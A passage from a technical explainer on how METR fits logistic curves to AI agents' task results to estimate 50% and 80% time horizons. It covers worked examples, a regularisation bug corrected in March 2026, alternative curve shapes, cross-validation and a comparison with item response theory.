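The square root is a compromise that counts the crossword family four times as much as the single task, rather than sixteen times as much or equally. The data don't show that this is exactly right, since the right weighting depends on how similar the tasks in each family are.

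In METR's TH1.0 suite, the weights mostly reduce the influence of the very short tasks. The 66 tasks of up to 30 seconds belong to just five families, while the 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46. If the families within each collection were equally large, the weights would reduce the short tasks' share of the two collections' combined weight from 40% to about 21%. But METR found that removing the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

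### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts five equally weighted tasks eight times each. It always passes the one-minute task but passes the 16-hour task only once. An optimizer adjusts the 50% horizon h and the slope β until the log-likelihood stops improving. The best fit has a horizon of about 115 minutes and a slope of 0.88.

| Task length | Passes out of 8 | Observed success | Success on the fitted curve | Expected passes |
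|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 | 100% | 98.5% | 7.9 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 87.5% | 89.7% | 7.2 |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 62.5% | 64.1% | 5.1 |
| 240 minutes | 3 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 2.7 |
| 960 minutes | 1 | 12.5% | 13.3% | 1.1 |

The 115-minute horizon lies between the 60-minute task, which the agent passed more than half the time, and the 240-minute task, which it passed less than half the time. A straight line between these two points on a logarithmic time axis would cross 50% at 120 minutes, close to the curve's estimate. The expected passes add up to 24, the same as the actual passes. These totals always match for the best fit when the weights are equal, so comparing them is a quick way to check a calculation.

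Other fits are also plausible. If the horizon were 60 minutes, about half the best-fit value, and the slope stayed the same, the agent's results would be about 2.5 times less probable, which is only weak evidence against the shorter horizon. Forty attempts on five tasks can show roughly where the horizon is, but a published figure also needs a confidence interval, which METR calculates by resampling its data.

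### Horizons at other success rates

To find the horizon at another success rate, turn the odds formula upside down and solve it for t:

1/p − 1 = (t / h)^β

t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so t equals h. At 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so the 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/β). With the unrounded values from the worked example, that horizon is 115.5 × 0.209, or about 24 minutes. The same calculation gives about ten minutes at 90% and a little over nine hours at 20%.

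The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on the slope. It is 4 for a slope of 1 and about 10 for a slope of 0.6. The 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes of 1 to about 0.77.

The calculation also works in reverse, so anyone who knows an agent's 50% and 80% horizons can recover its slope. METR's March note puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. It also gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes after a correction for noise in the task lengths, which raised the figure by 9%. The uncorrected 80% horizon must therefore have been about 70 minutes, and the slope is:

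β = log 4 / log(719 / 70) ≈ 1.386 / 2.329 ≈ 0.6

With this slope, the whole curve for Claude Opus 4.6 can be reconstructed:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 123 hours | 20% |

The curve is very flat. It predicts one failure in every 50 attempts at one-minute tasks, which are about as hard as looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia. Doubling the task length from 12 hours to 24 hours (three working days) lowers the predicted success rate by only ten percentage points.

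The predictions for long tasks are the least certain. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that the data hardly constrain this end of the curve. The 24-hour figure rests on few tasks, and the 123-hour figure is an extrapolation. The curve's flatness may come partly from the choice of a logistic function, since a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the fit.

### Why 50 percent

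Kwa and colleagues do not give one explicit reason for using 50%, but it has a mathematical advantage. The 50% horizon is the parameter h itself, so reading it off doesn't require the slope, β. A horizon at any other level depends on both h and β and includes the errors in both.

A 50% horizon also takes the fewest attempts to estimate. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses a given level p, an evaluator needs attempts at tasks of about that length. For the same precision and the same slope parameter, the number of independent attempts needed is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), so an 80% horizon needs about 1.6 times as many as a 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon about 25 times as many. Near 99% the curve is almost level, so a small error in the success rate corresponds to a large error in task length.

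Broken tasks also distort the result less at 50%. Suppose 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible because of a bug. An agent that would otherwise succeed half the time would succeed 49% of the time, which would shorten the 50% horizon in the worked example by less than 5%. But even a flawless agent could never score above 98%.

None of this makes 50% a sensible standard for delegating work. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, calls the level arbitrary and low in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a May 2026 newsletter post. He argues that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a chart of 50% horizons does not address. He also disputes that Claude Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks, since the same tasks would leave plenty of room at an 80% or 95% success threshold.

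Marcus is right that the 50% horizon is weak evidence of dependable work. METR makes a similar point in its January note on the limits of its method, which says that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. He is also right that, for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, the curve crosses 80% well inside the range of the tasks. But using a higher level would require more data and fewer faulty tasks. The 50% level works well for comparing models but poorly for deciding whether to trust a model with a particular job.

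The choice of success threshold made little difference to the trend in the 2025 paper. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

The 50% and 80% horizons come from one curve with two parameters. All the tasks influence both parameters, including tasks far longer than the 80% horizon, so an agent's 80% horizon can change even if its results on short tasks stay the same.

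The agent in the worked example shows how odd the result can be. Suppose a new version passes the 16-hour task three times instead of once and does equally well on the other four tasks. It has improved on one task and got worse at nothing. The computer has to flatten the curve to fit the new result:

| | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass on the 16-hour task | 0.88 | 115 minutes | 24 minutes |
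| Three passes on the 16-hour task | 0.63 | 197 minutes | 22 minutes |

The 50% horizon rises by about 70%, but the 80% horizon falls by about 10%. Someone who looked only at the 80% figures would conclude that the new version was slightly less reliable, even though it did at least as well on every task. METR's January note acknowledges that better results on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon.

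The curve is also symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, so the ratio of the 20% horizon to the 50% horizon always equals the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 that ratio is about ten, which puts the 20% horizon at 123 hours. Real agents' success rates need not follow this symmetry exactly. An agent could be very reliable on short tasks but have a success rate that drops sharply beyond a certain length, or it could make careless mistakes at every length.

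METR could use a more flexible curve that fits the top and bottom separately. The January note says this would be better and explains why METR had not done it. The 80% horizon was something of an afterthought, meant as a check on the 50% result. METR also wanted a method that was easy to understand, and it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Calculation time mattered too, because reproducing the full analysis takes something like 300,000 logistic fits, most of them for the confidence intervals. The note recommends a more flexible curve to anyone who wants to measure higher success rates and has a large enough benchmark.

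The shared curve also weakens METR's inference from the similar trends. On its page of current estimates, METR says it expects the true horizons at higher success rates to grow at very similar rates because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If every agent had the same slope, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two would automatically grow at the same rate. But METR estimates a separate slope for each agent, so the agreement is not guaranteed and is some evidence that slopes stayed fairly stable. It can't confirm what happens at 99%, where the curve's prediction depends on its assumed shape. Claude Opus 4.6 is also a reason for caution, because its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a much larger gap than in the 2025 paper.

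### What a 99% horizon would require

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent. It is about 38 seconds in the worked example, which is shorter than the shortest task in the data, and about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because the data behind them are inadequate.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The number is high because failures are rare at that level, and an agent that fails 1% of the time would fail only about three of 300 tasks. If an agent passed all 300, an evaluator could be fairly confident that its success rate was at least 99%, since an agent with a higher failure rate would do this less than 5% of the time. METR's suite has only 66 very short tasks. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 66 in about half of all evaluations, so a perfect score on them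 is compatible with a success rate below 99%.

Five bands would need 1,500 tasks, more than six times as many as TH1.1 has in total. Running the agent more often on the existing tasks would not be a substitute, because the agent may fail on unusual kinds of tasks that the existing ones don't include. For the same reason, METR wants the tasks to be diverse and realistic, so that they include whatever would make the agent fail in actual use.

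The tasks must also be almost free of errors, with far fewer than one in 100 broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks at every length were broken, no agent could pass 99% of them at any length, and METR would have to estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model. According to METR's page, tasks that current agents pass 99% of the time are also very short, and such tasks are harder to design and to time people on reliably.

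### The regularisation mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its horizons since it introduced the measure. Its software had not simply been maximising the log-likelihood. It had also been subtracting a penalty for steep slopes:

C × log-likelihood − β²

Analysts often use this technique, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting random noise. A penalty pulls the model's parameters towards zero unless the data strongly support larger values. The constant C determines how much the data count relative to the penalty. METR had set C to 10, low enough for the penalty to affect the results.

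A slope of zero would mean that agents were equally good at tasks of every length, so zero is a strange value to pull the slope towards. METR wrote in its March note that doing so was not well motivated, though pulling the slope towards the average slope might make sense.

In the worked example, the penalty with C = 10 reduces the slope from 0.88 to 0.80. The 80% horizon drops from 24 minutes to 20, but the 50% horizon rises by only about one minute. The size of the effect depends on the number of tasks and the scale of their weights, so the example shows only the direction of the error in METR's data.

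The 50% horizon stays nearly the same here because it is near the middle of the informative tasks, which the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. The penalty applies only to the slope, so the curve still has to match the agent's overall success rate. As the curve flattens, it pivots around a point among these tasks. Flattening moves the 50% horizon away from the pivot, making it longer if it is above the pivot and shorter if it is below.

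Two invented agents illustrate this. The strong one passes 75% of two-hour tasks, the weak one passes 25% of ten-minute tasks, and these success rates stay the same when the slope changes:

| Agent | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.65 | 10.8 hours | 77 minutes |
| Strong, flatter curve | 0.60 | 12.5 hours | 74 minutes |
| Weak | 0.65 | 111 seconds | 13 seconds |
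| Weak, flatter curve | 0.60 | 96 seconds | 10 seconds |

A small change in slope lengthens the strong agent's 50% horizon by 15% and shortens the weak agent's by 13%, while shortening both 80% horizons. METR reports the same pattern in its real data. A strong agent's curve pivots well below the agent's horizon because the suite has few tasks beyond that horizon, and none longer than 30 hours, to constrain the fit.

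Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction turns a 15-hour horizon into 12 hours, so the old figures were up to 25% too high. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more. METR left the penalty in its code because that was simpler, but C is now 100,000, so the penalty has no practical effect.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the regularisation and found that it made little difference to the trend. That check was reasonable, but it could not rule out an error in the horizons of much stronger models, because the best model in the paper had a horizon of under two hours and the suite had many longer tasks to constrain its curve. The mistake became important as horizons approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

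An error of up to 25% is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. But the error raised the horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest, so it exaggerated the growth between them. Horizons that METR published before 3 March 2026, including the 214 minutes for GPT-5 in its January announcement of TH1.1, come from the penalised fit. They need to be recalculated with the corrected code before they can be compared with later figures.

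## Checking the shape of the curve

Fitting finds the logistic curve that best matches an agent's results, but it does not test whether a logistic curve is the right shape. Several other shapes match METR's data about as well. For Claude Opus 4.6, they give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of two.

### What a few easy failures do

A logistic curve implies that an agent almost never fails very short tasks. With a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, the predicted success rate is 99.2% on a one-minute task and 99.9% on a six-second one. Real agents occasionally fail such tasks, perhaps because they misread an instruction or the task is faulty.

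A few failures on tasks that the agent was predicted to almost certainly pass can flatten the whole curve, because the fitting rule penalises confident errors heavily. If an agent passes 90% of a group of tasks, a curve that predicted a 99.9% pass rate scores about as badly on them as one that predicted 50%.

The agent in the worked example passed the one-minute task in all eight attempts. Suppose it fails one of them and its other results stay the same:

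| Task length | Observed success | Original curve | Curve after one easy failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100%, now 87.5% | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| 10 minutes | 87.5% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| 60 minutes | 62.5% | 64.1% | 57.3% |
| 240 minutes | 37.5% | 34.4% | 36.0% |
| 960 minutes | 12.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% |

The 50% horizon drops from about 115 minutes to 96, and the 80% horizon drops from about 24 minutes to 10. The predicted success rate on the 16-hour task rises from 13% to 19%, although the agent did no better on it.

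For a strong agent, that rise at the long end can push the 50% horizon up. Take an agent that passes the same five tasks 8, 8, 7, 6 and 4 times out of eight, and let it fail one of its one-minute attempts too:

| Agent | One-minute task | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 | 0.88 | 115 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Original | 7 of 8 | 0.63 | 96 minutes | 10 minutes |
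| Strong | 8 of 8 | 0.87 | 14.6 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Strong | 7 of 8 | 0.43 | 36.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The strong agent did worse, yet its 50% horizon more than doubled. As with the regularisation mistake, this happened because the suite has no tasks well beyond the strong agent's horizon to keep the flatter curve low at those lengths. The example exaggerates the effect because the one-minute task makes up a fifth of the suite.

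METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions found the same effect in real data. METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Of the models tested this way, only Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, lost much of its 50% horizon.

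METR also found that leaving out the SWAA tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, changes horizons by less than 10%, so the troublesome failures are probably on tasks of one to 15 minutes. Those failures matter for judging how dependable an agent is. But they are weak evidence about whether it can do a 12-hour task, so they should not add three hours to its horizon.

### A half-life for AI agents

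The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler curve with an explanation attached. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and its 50% horizon, h, is its half-life:

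p = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of two hours passes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Doubling the task length squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

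Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × log p / log 0.5

At 80%, log 0.8 / log 0.5 is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. A quick check is that three stretches with an 80% chance each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or roughly one half. At 99%, the ratio is 0.0145, or about one seventieth. For an agent with a two-hour half-life, the results are:

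| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 10 seconds |

A constant failure rate would arise if tasks were chains of subtasks, with more subtasks in longer tasks, and failing any one subtask meant failing the whole task. It would also mean that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes, since an agent that could repair an early error could still complete the task.

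Ord drew his curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He considered it an advantage that his curves have one parameter instead of two. He did not run a formal test, but called for one.

The 80% horizons had already given reason to doubt Ord's model. It predicts that they are 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter. Ord considered the factor of four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error, but the measured factors are all larger than the model predicts. METR's regularisation mistake, which shortened 80% horizons, may explain part of the difference.

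The constant-failure-rate model fitted people less well than agents. The human baseliners succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, or the figures may combine results from stronger and weaker people.

### The Weibull curve

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive, adds a second number, k, to Ord's formula:

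p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If k is above 1, the failure rate rises.

Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, around 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. At twice its 50% horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 25% under the half-life model. At a tenth of the horizon, it succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 93%.

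The same analysis found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are close for mid-length tasks but differ for very short and very long ones. Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The gap is smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's two fits imply 99% horizons of about 8 and 20 seconds, though both are extrapolations into a range where the data don't show which curve fits better.

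### Why the curve cannot show how agents fail

A k below 1 does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours for some agent, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The failure rate is constant within each task, but not in the average:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
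|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% |

If the average followed a single half-life, a success rate of 59% at one hour would fall to 35% at two hours and 12% at four. The average falls more slowly because, beyond an hour or two, nearly all successes come from the easy tasks. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

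Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less could come either from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks in which the failure rate rises. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the table, the chance that two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed is 87% for an easy task and 6% for a hard one. The average is 47%, which is also the chance of passing a single two-hour task. If failure rates are constant during a task, the curve for two successes is therefore the ordinary curve shifted left by one doubling of task length. A larger shift suggests that failure rates fall during a task, and a smaller one suggests that they rise.

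Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the side of falling rates. For the five strongest models in the TH1.0 data, the intervals pointed to rising rates. The evidence from TH1.1 is weaker because the same result disappears for all ten of the strongest models when only tasks with timed human baselines are counted. The paper is a new single-author preprint. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao checked the results. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data cannot confirm.

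Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Errors might accumulate as an agent works, or a task that takes people twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an AI. To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Until someone does this, a horizon curve is poor evidence for any account of how agents fail, including Ord's model of a task as a chain of subtasks.

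### METR's alternative fits

METR compared its logistic curve with about ten alternatives in March 2026. Most of them reduce the influence of easy failures in some way:

- A shared slope gives all models the same steepness, so that only the horizon differs between them.
- A reliability ceiling multiplies every prediction by 0.995, so that even the easiest task carries a 0.5% risk of failure. Research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts inspired the number, but METR did not choose it carefully.
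- A Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly. If a logistic and a Cauchy curve both have a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, they predict 98% and 92% success on a one-minute task.
- Least-squares fitting keeps the logistic or Cauchy shape but changes the penalty. Missing the observed success rate by ten percentage points costs the same everywhere on the curve, so confident errors no longer dominate.
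- Non-parametric methods assume no formula. The simplest takes the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

METR also tried the Weibull curve, and a version of the reliability ceiling in which repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. The table shows approximate horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 under four of the fits, worked out from METR's noise-corrected figures by removing the correction:

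| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Reliability ceiling | 11 hours 10 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 hours 10 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 96 minutes |

Under reasonable alternatives to METR's standard curve, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of curve. The direction of the changes suggests that the standard curve makes the leading models look somewhat more capable on long tasks, and less reliable on short ones, than they are. METR notes that the alternative estimates stay within its wide confidence intervals. It did not spend long on each alternative, so some may contain mistakes.

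### Testing the fits on unseen tasks

A flexible curve can always get closer to the data it was fitted to, so closeness alone is a poor way to choose between fits. METR instead tested how well each one predicts results it has not seen, with a method called leave-one-family-out cross-validation:

1. Remove all of one model's attempts at one task family, such as the crossword puzzles.
2. Fit the curve to the model's remaining results.
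3. Use that curve to predict the model's success rate on each task in the missing family.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual results, and repeat for every family and every model.

Removing single tasks would be too easy a test, because the tasks in a family are so similar.

The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best, by both squared error and likelihood. The Weibull curve, one of the non-parametric methods and most of the other logistic fits came next, with similar scores to one another. METR also tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger, until all the slopes were the same. This is probably because each model has too few results to estimate its slope accurately, so a separate estimate adds more noise than information.

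Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 26 AI systems, leaving out about a fifth of the task families at a time. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of prediction quality. Separate slopes did slightly better on the other, a measure of the 50% horizon itself, which weighted every task equally and counted failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. A shared spline, a flexible curve that they introduced in October 2026, predicted better still.

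A shared slope also removes the strange results of the earlier examples. If the slope can't change, an extra success always lengthens the horizon at every success rate, and an extra failure shortens it. If the strong agent's slope were fixed at 0.87, the failed one-minute attempt would lower its 50% horizon from 14.6 hours to 11.3, instead of raising it to 36.5.

However, a shared slope cannot show whether one agent is unusually erratic on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6 when fitted alone, while the shared slope is about 0.84. If that difference is real, the shared slope overstates the model's reliability on short tasks. The cross-validation can't show whether the difference is real for a single model, because it averages over all of them. The shared slope is still the better default for comparing models by their 50% horizons.

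### What to check on a new fit

An evaluator can find most of these problems with a few extra calculations:

- Plot the agent's success rate in bands of task length on top of the curve. Scatter is normal, but several neighbouring bands on the same side of the curve mean that the shape is wrong there.
- Read the transcripts of failures on the shortest tasks, and repair any task that is at fault. Then fit the curve again with the remaining easy failures changed to successes. If the 50% horizon falls, the easy tasks were inflating it.
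- Make sure that the suite has plenty of tasks longer than the 50% horizon.
- Fit at least a shared slope and one curve that allows more failures on easy tasks, and publish the range. If two agents change places from one fit to another, the data do not support a ranking.
- Compare the fits on task families that the evaluator left out, and prefer the simpler one if they predict about equally well.

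## Comparing the fit with item response theory

METR adapted its curve from item response theory (IRT), a set of methods used in school testing to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the students' answers. METR estimates only the agent's ability and uses the time a task takes humans as its difficulty. The horizon can therefore be expressed in units of time, but METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

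### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A student who gets 70% on an easy exam may know less than one who gets 50% on a hard exam. IRT makes the two comparable by placing students and questions on the same scale. The simplest version, called the Rasch or one-parameter model, predicts the chance of a correct answer like this:

p = σ(θ − b)

θ (theta) is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's curve. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher.

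The two-parameter model adds a number for each question, its discrimination, a:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination describes how sharply a question separates stronger students from weaker ones. Take two questions of the same difficulty and two students, one a unit above that difficulty and one a unit below:

| | Stronger student | Weaker student |
|---|---|---|
| Question with discrimination 2 | 88% | 12% |
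| Question with discrimination 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

A correct answer to the question with discrimination 2 is good evidence of ability. If the discrimination were zero, both students would have a 50% chance of answering correctly, so the answer would be no evidence of their ability. A three-parameter model also allows for lucky guesses.

A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the students' answers, by searching for the values that together make those answers most probable. A question that only strong students get right gets a high difficulty, and students who answer such questions correctly get a high ability.

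The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding five to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 1.3 is meaningful only relative to the difficulties of the questions.

### METR's formula beside the two-parameter model

METR's formula has the same form:

- **IRT:** p = σ(a(θ − b))
- **METR:** p = σ(β(log h − log t))

| Role | Two-parameter IRT | METR's curve |
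|---|---|---|
| Ability | θ, learned from the results | log h, the logarithm of the 50% horizon, learned from the results |
| Difficulty | b, learned from the results | log t, the logarithm of task length, fixed in advance |
| Steepness | a, one for each task | β, one for each agent |

METR's formula differs from IRT in that it bases task difficulty on how long people take, instead of on the AI systems' results. It also fits the slope of the success curve for each agent instead of for each task.

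In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues compare their method with standard IRT and give three reasons for the changes. IRT estimates all the difficulties from all the agents' scores, so one agent's estimated ability can depend on how the others did, whereas METR calculates each horizon separately. IRT also produces abstract ability scores that would still need converting into hours. Finally, METR's version needs fewer parameters because the study had far more tasks than agents. With 170 tasks and 16 models, a two-parameter IRT model would have 356 parameters, compared with 32 for METR's curve.

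The appendix also describes a drawback of METR's formula. IRT can calculate how much each task reveals about an agent of a given ability, a quantity called Fisher information. In the two-parameter model, it equals a²p(1 − p). For an agent with an even chance on both tasks, one attempt at a task with discrimination 2 is as informative as 16 attempts at a task with discrimination 0.5. An evaluator could use this to choose a short list of informative tasks and save a lot of computing. METR's formula can't guide the choice of individual tasks in this way because it has no separate discrimination parameter for each one.

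The appendix compares only the structure of the two methods. It doesn't fit an IRT model to METR's data, so it can't show how much doing so would change the horizons.

### What fixed difficulty gains and loses

The main gain is that ability is expressed in the time tasks take people. If an agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours, its ability is two hours, and readers can understand that figure without knowing anything about the other agents. A precedent from school testing is the Lexile Framework, which ties reading ability to the difficulty of texts.

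The scale also stays the same when the set of agents changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1.0 horizons, and leaving out the other 19 could not affect the estimates for those 14. Even with fixed difficulty, however, changing the tasks can change a model's horizon. GPT-5, for example, has different horizons on the two suites.

METR's curve can't account for a task being unusually easy or hard for AI. Suppose 20 agents, each with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 1, attempt three tasks that each take people an hour. Eighteen agents pass the first task, ten pass the second and two pass the third. METR gives all three tasks the same difficulty. An IRT model would estimate that they are about as hard for these agents as typical tasks that take people seven minutes, one hour and nine hours, respectively.

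This matters most when a suite has few tasks of a given length. If most of its eight-hour tasks happen to suit AI systems, nearly every strong agent's horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues say this is why errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction.

### When two agents' curves cross

In the two-parameter model, an agent with higher ability has a better chance of success on every task with a discrimination above zero. Agents therefore rank in the same order on all of these tasks, but the order of tasks by difficulty can differ between agents. In the exam example, the question with discrimination 2 was the easier one for the stronger student and the harder one for the weaker student.

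In METR's formula, by contrast, longer tasks are harder for every agent, but the ranking of agents can change with task length. If two agents have different slopes, their curves cross at some point, so the agent that does better on long tasks does worse on short ones.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1.0 was a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. The two horizons imply a slope of about 0.58.

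For comparison, a hypothetical older agent with the same 50% horizon as GPT-5 on TH1.0 (138 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would have a slope of about 0.85.

| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5, predicted success | Imagined older agent, predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| 5 minutes | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| 27 minutes | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 138 minutes | 60.6% | 50.0% |
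| 289 minutes | 50.0% | 34.8% |

At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is more than twice as long as the older agent's. The two horizons are equal at 80%, and at 90% the older agent's is longer, at ten minutes compared with seven. Which agent is better here depends on the success rate chosen.

The Decoder concludes that Claude Opus 4.5 is mainly strong on longer tasks. The fitted curve shows this pattern, but the curve is weak evidence that the model was no more reliable than its predecessors on short tasks. The regularisation mistake, which METR had not yet corrected, and a few failures on easy tasks could each have shortened its 80% horizon. Giving all agents the same slope, which prevents their curves from crossing, also produces better predictions, and this suggests that some of the differences between agents' slopes are noise.

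### Why METR's slope is not a discrimination

METR's slope has the same place in the formula as IRT's discrimination, but it also depends on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a 60-minute horizon, and its success on tasks of typical difficulty follows a curve with a slope of 2. It passes a typical 15-minute task 94% of the time. Now suppose half the tasks at every length are as hard as typical tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a quarter as long. The agent passes the hard 15-minute tasks 50% of the time and the easy ones almost always, for an average of 75%. A curve through the averages at 15 and 60 minutes has a slope of only about 0.8.

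The 80% horizon then depends on how it is defined. The agent has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task of typical difficulty, but its average success rate over all tasks of the same length falls to 80% at about 12 minutes.

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a Bayesian IRT model to METR's data. He argued that METR's 80% horizons describe tasks of typical difficulty and overstate current capability roughly tenfold, because METR doesn't model the variation in difficulty. Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note on modelling assumptions, replied that the shape of METR's logistic curve already accounts for this variation.

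Barry is right about how the fit works. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, so variation in difficulty flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon, as in the example. Moss's distinction still matters for IRT users, because an IRT model estimates the steep curve for individual tasks. They have to average over the variation in difficulty before comparing the result with METR's horizon.

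### Learning how difficulty rises with time

An evaluator can also let IRT estimate each task's difficulty and then ask how that difficulty is related to human time. Nguyen and Fithian did this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their main model, each task's difficulty has three parts:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time into the average difficulty of tasks of that length. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It never decreases, and the data determine where it is steep or flat. The family effect allows all the tasks in a family, such as the crossword tasks, to be harder than average for their length, and the task effect does the same for a single task. All agents share one slope, as in the Rasch model.

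The model also accounts for an agent's tendency to get the same result on repeated attempts at a task, so extra attempts add less evidence. For each task length, Nguyen and Fithian average the predicted success over the variation in difficulty. The 50% horizon is the length at which this average is 50%.

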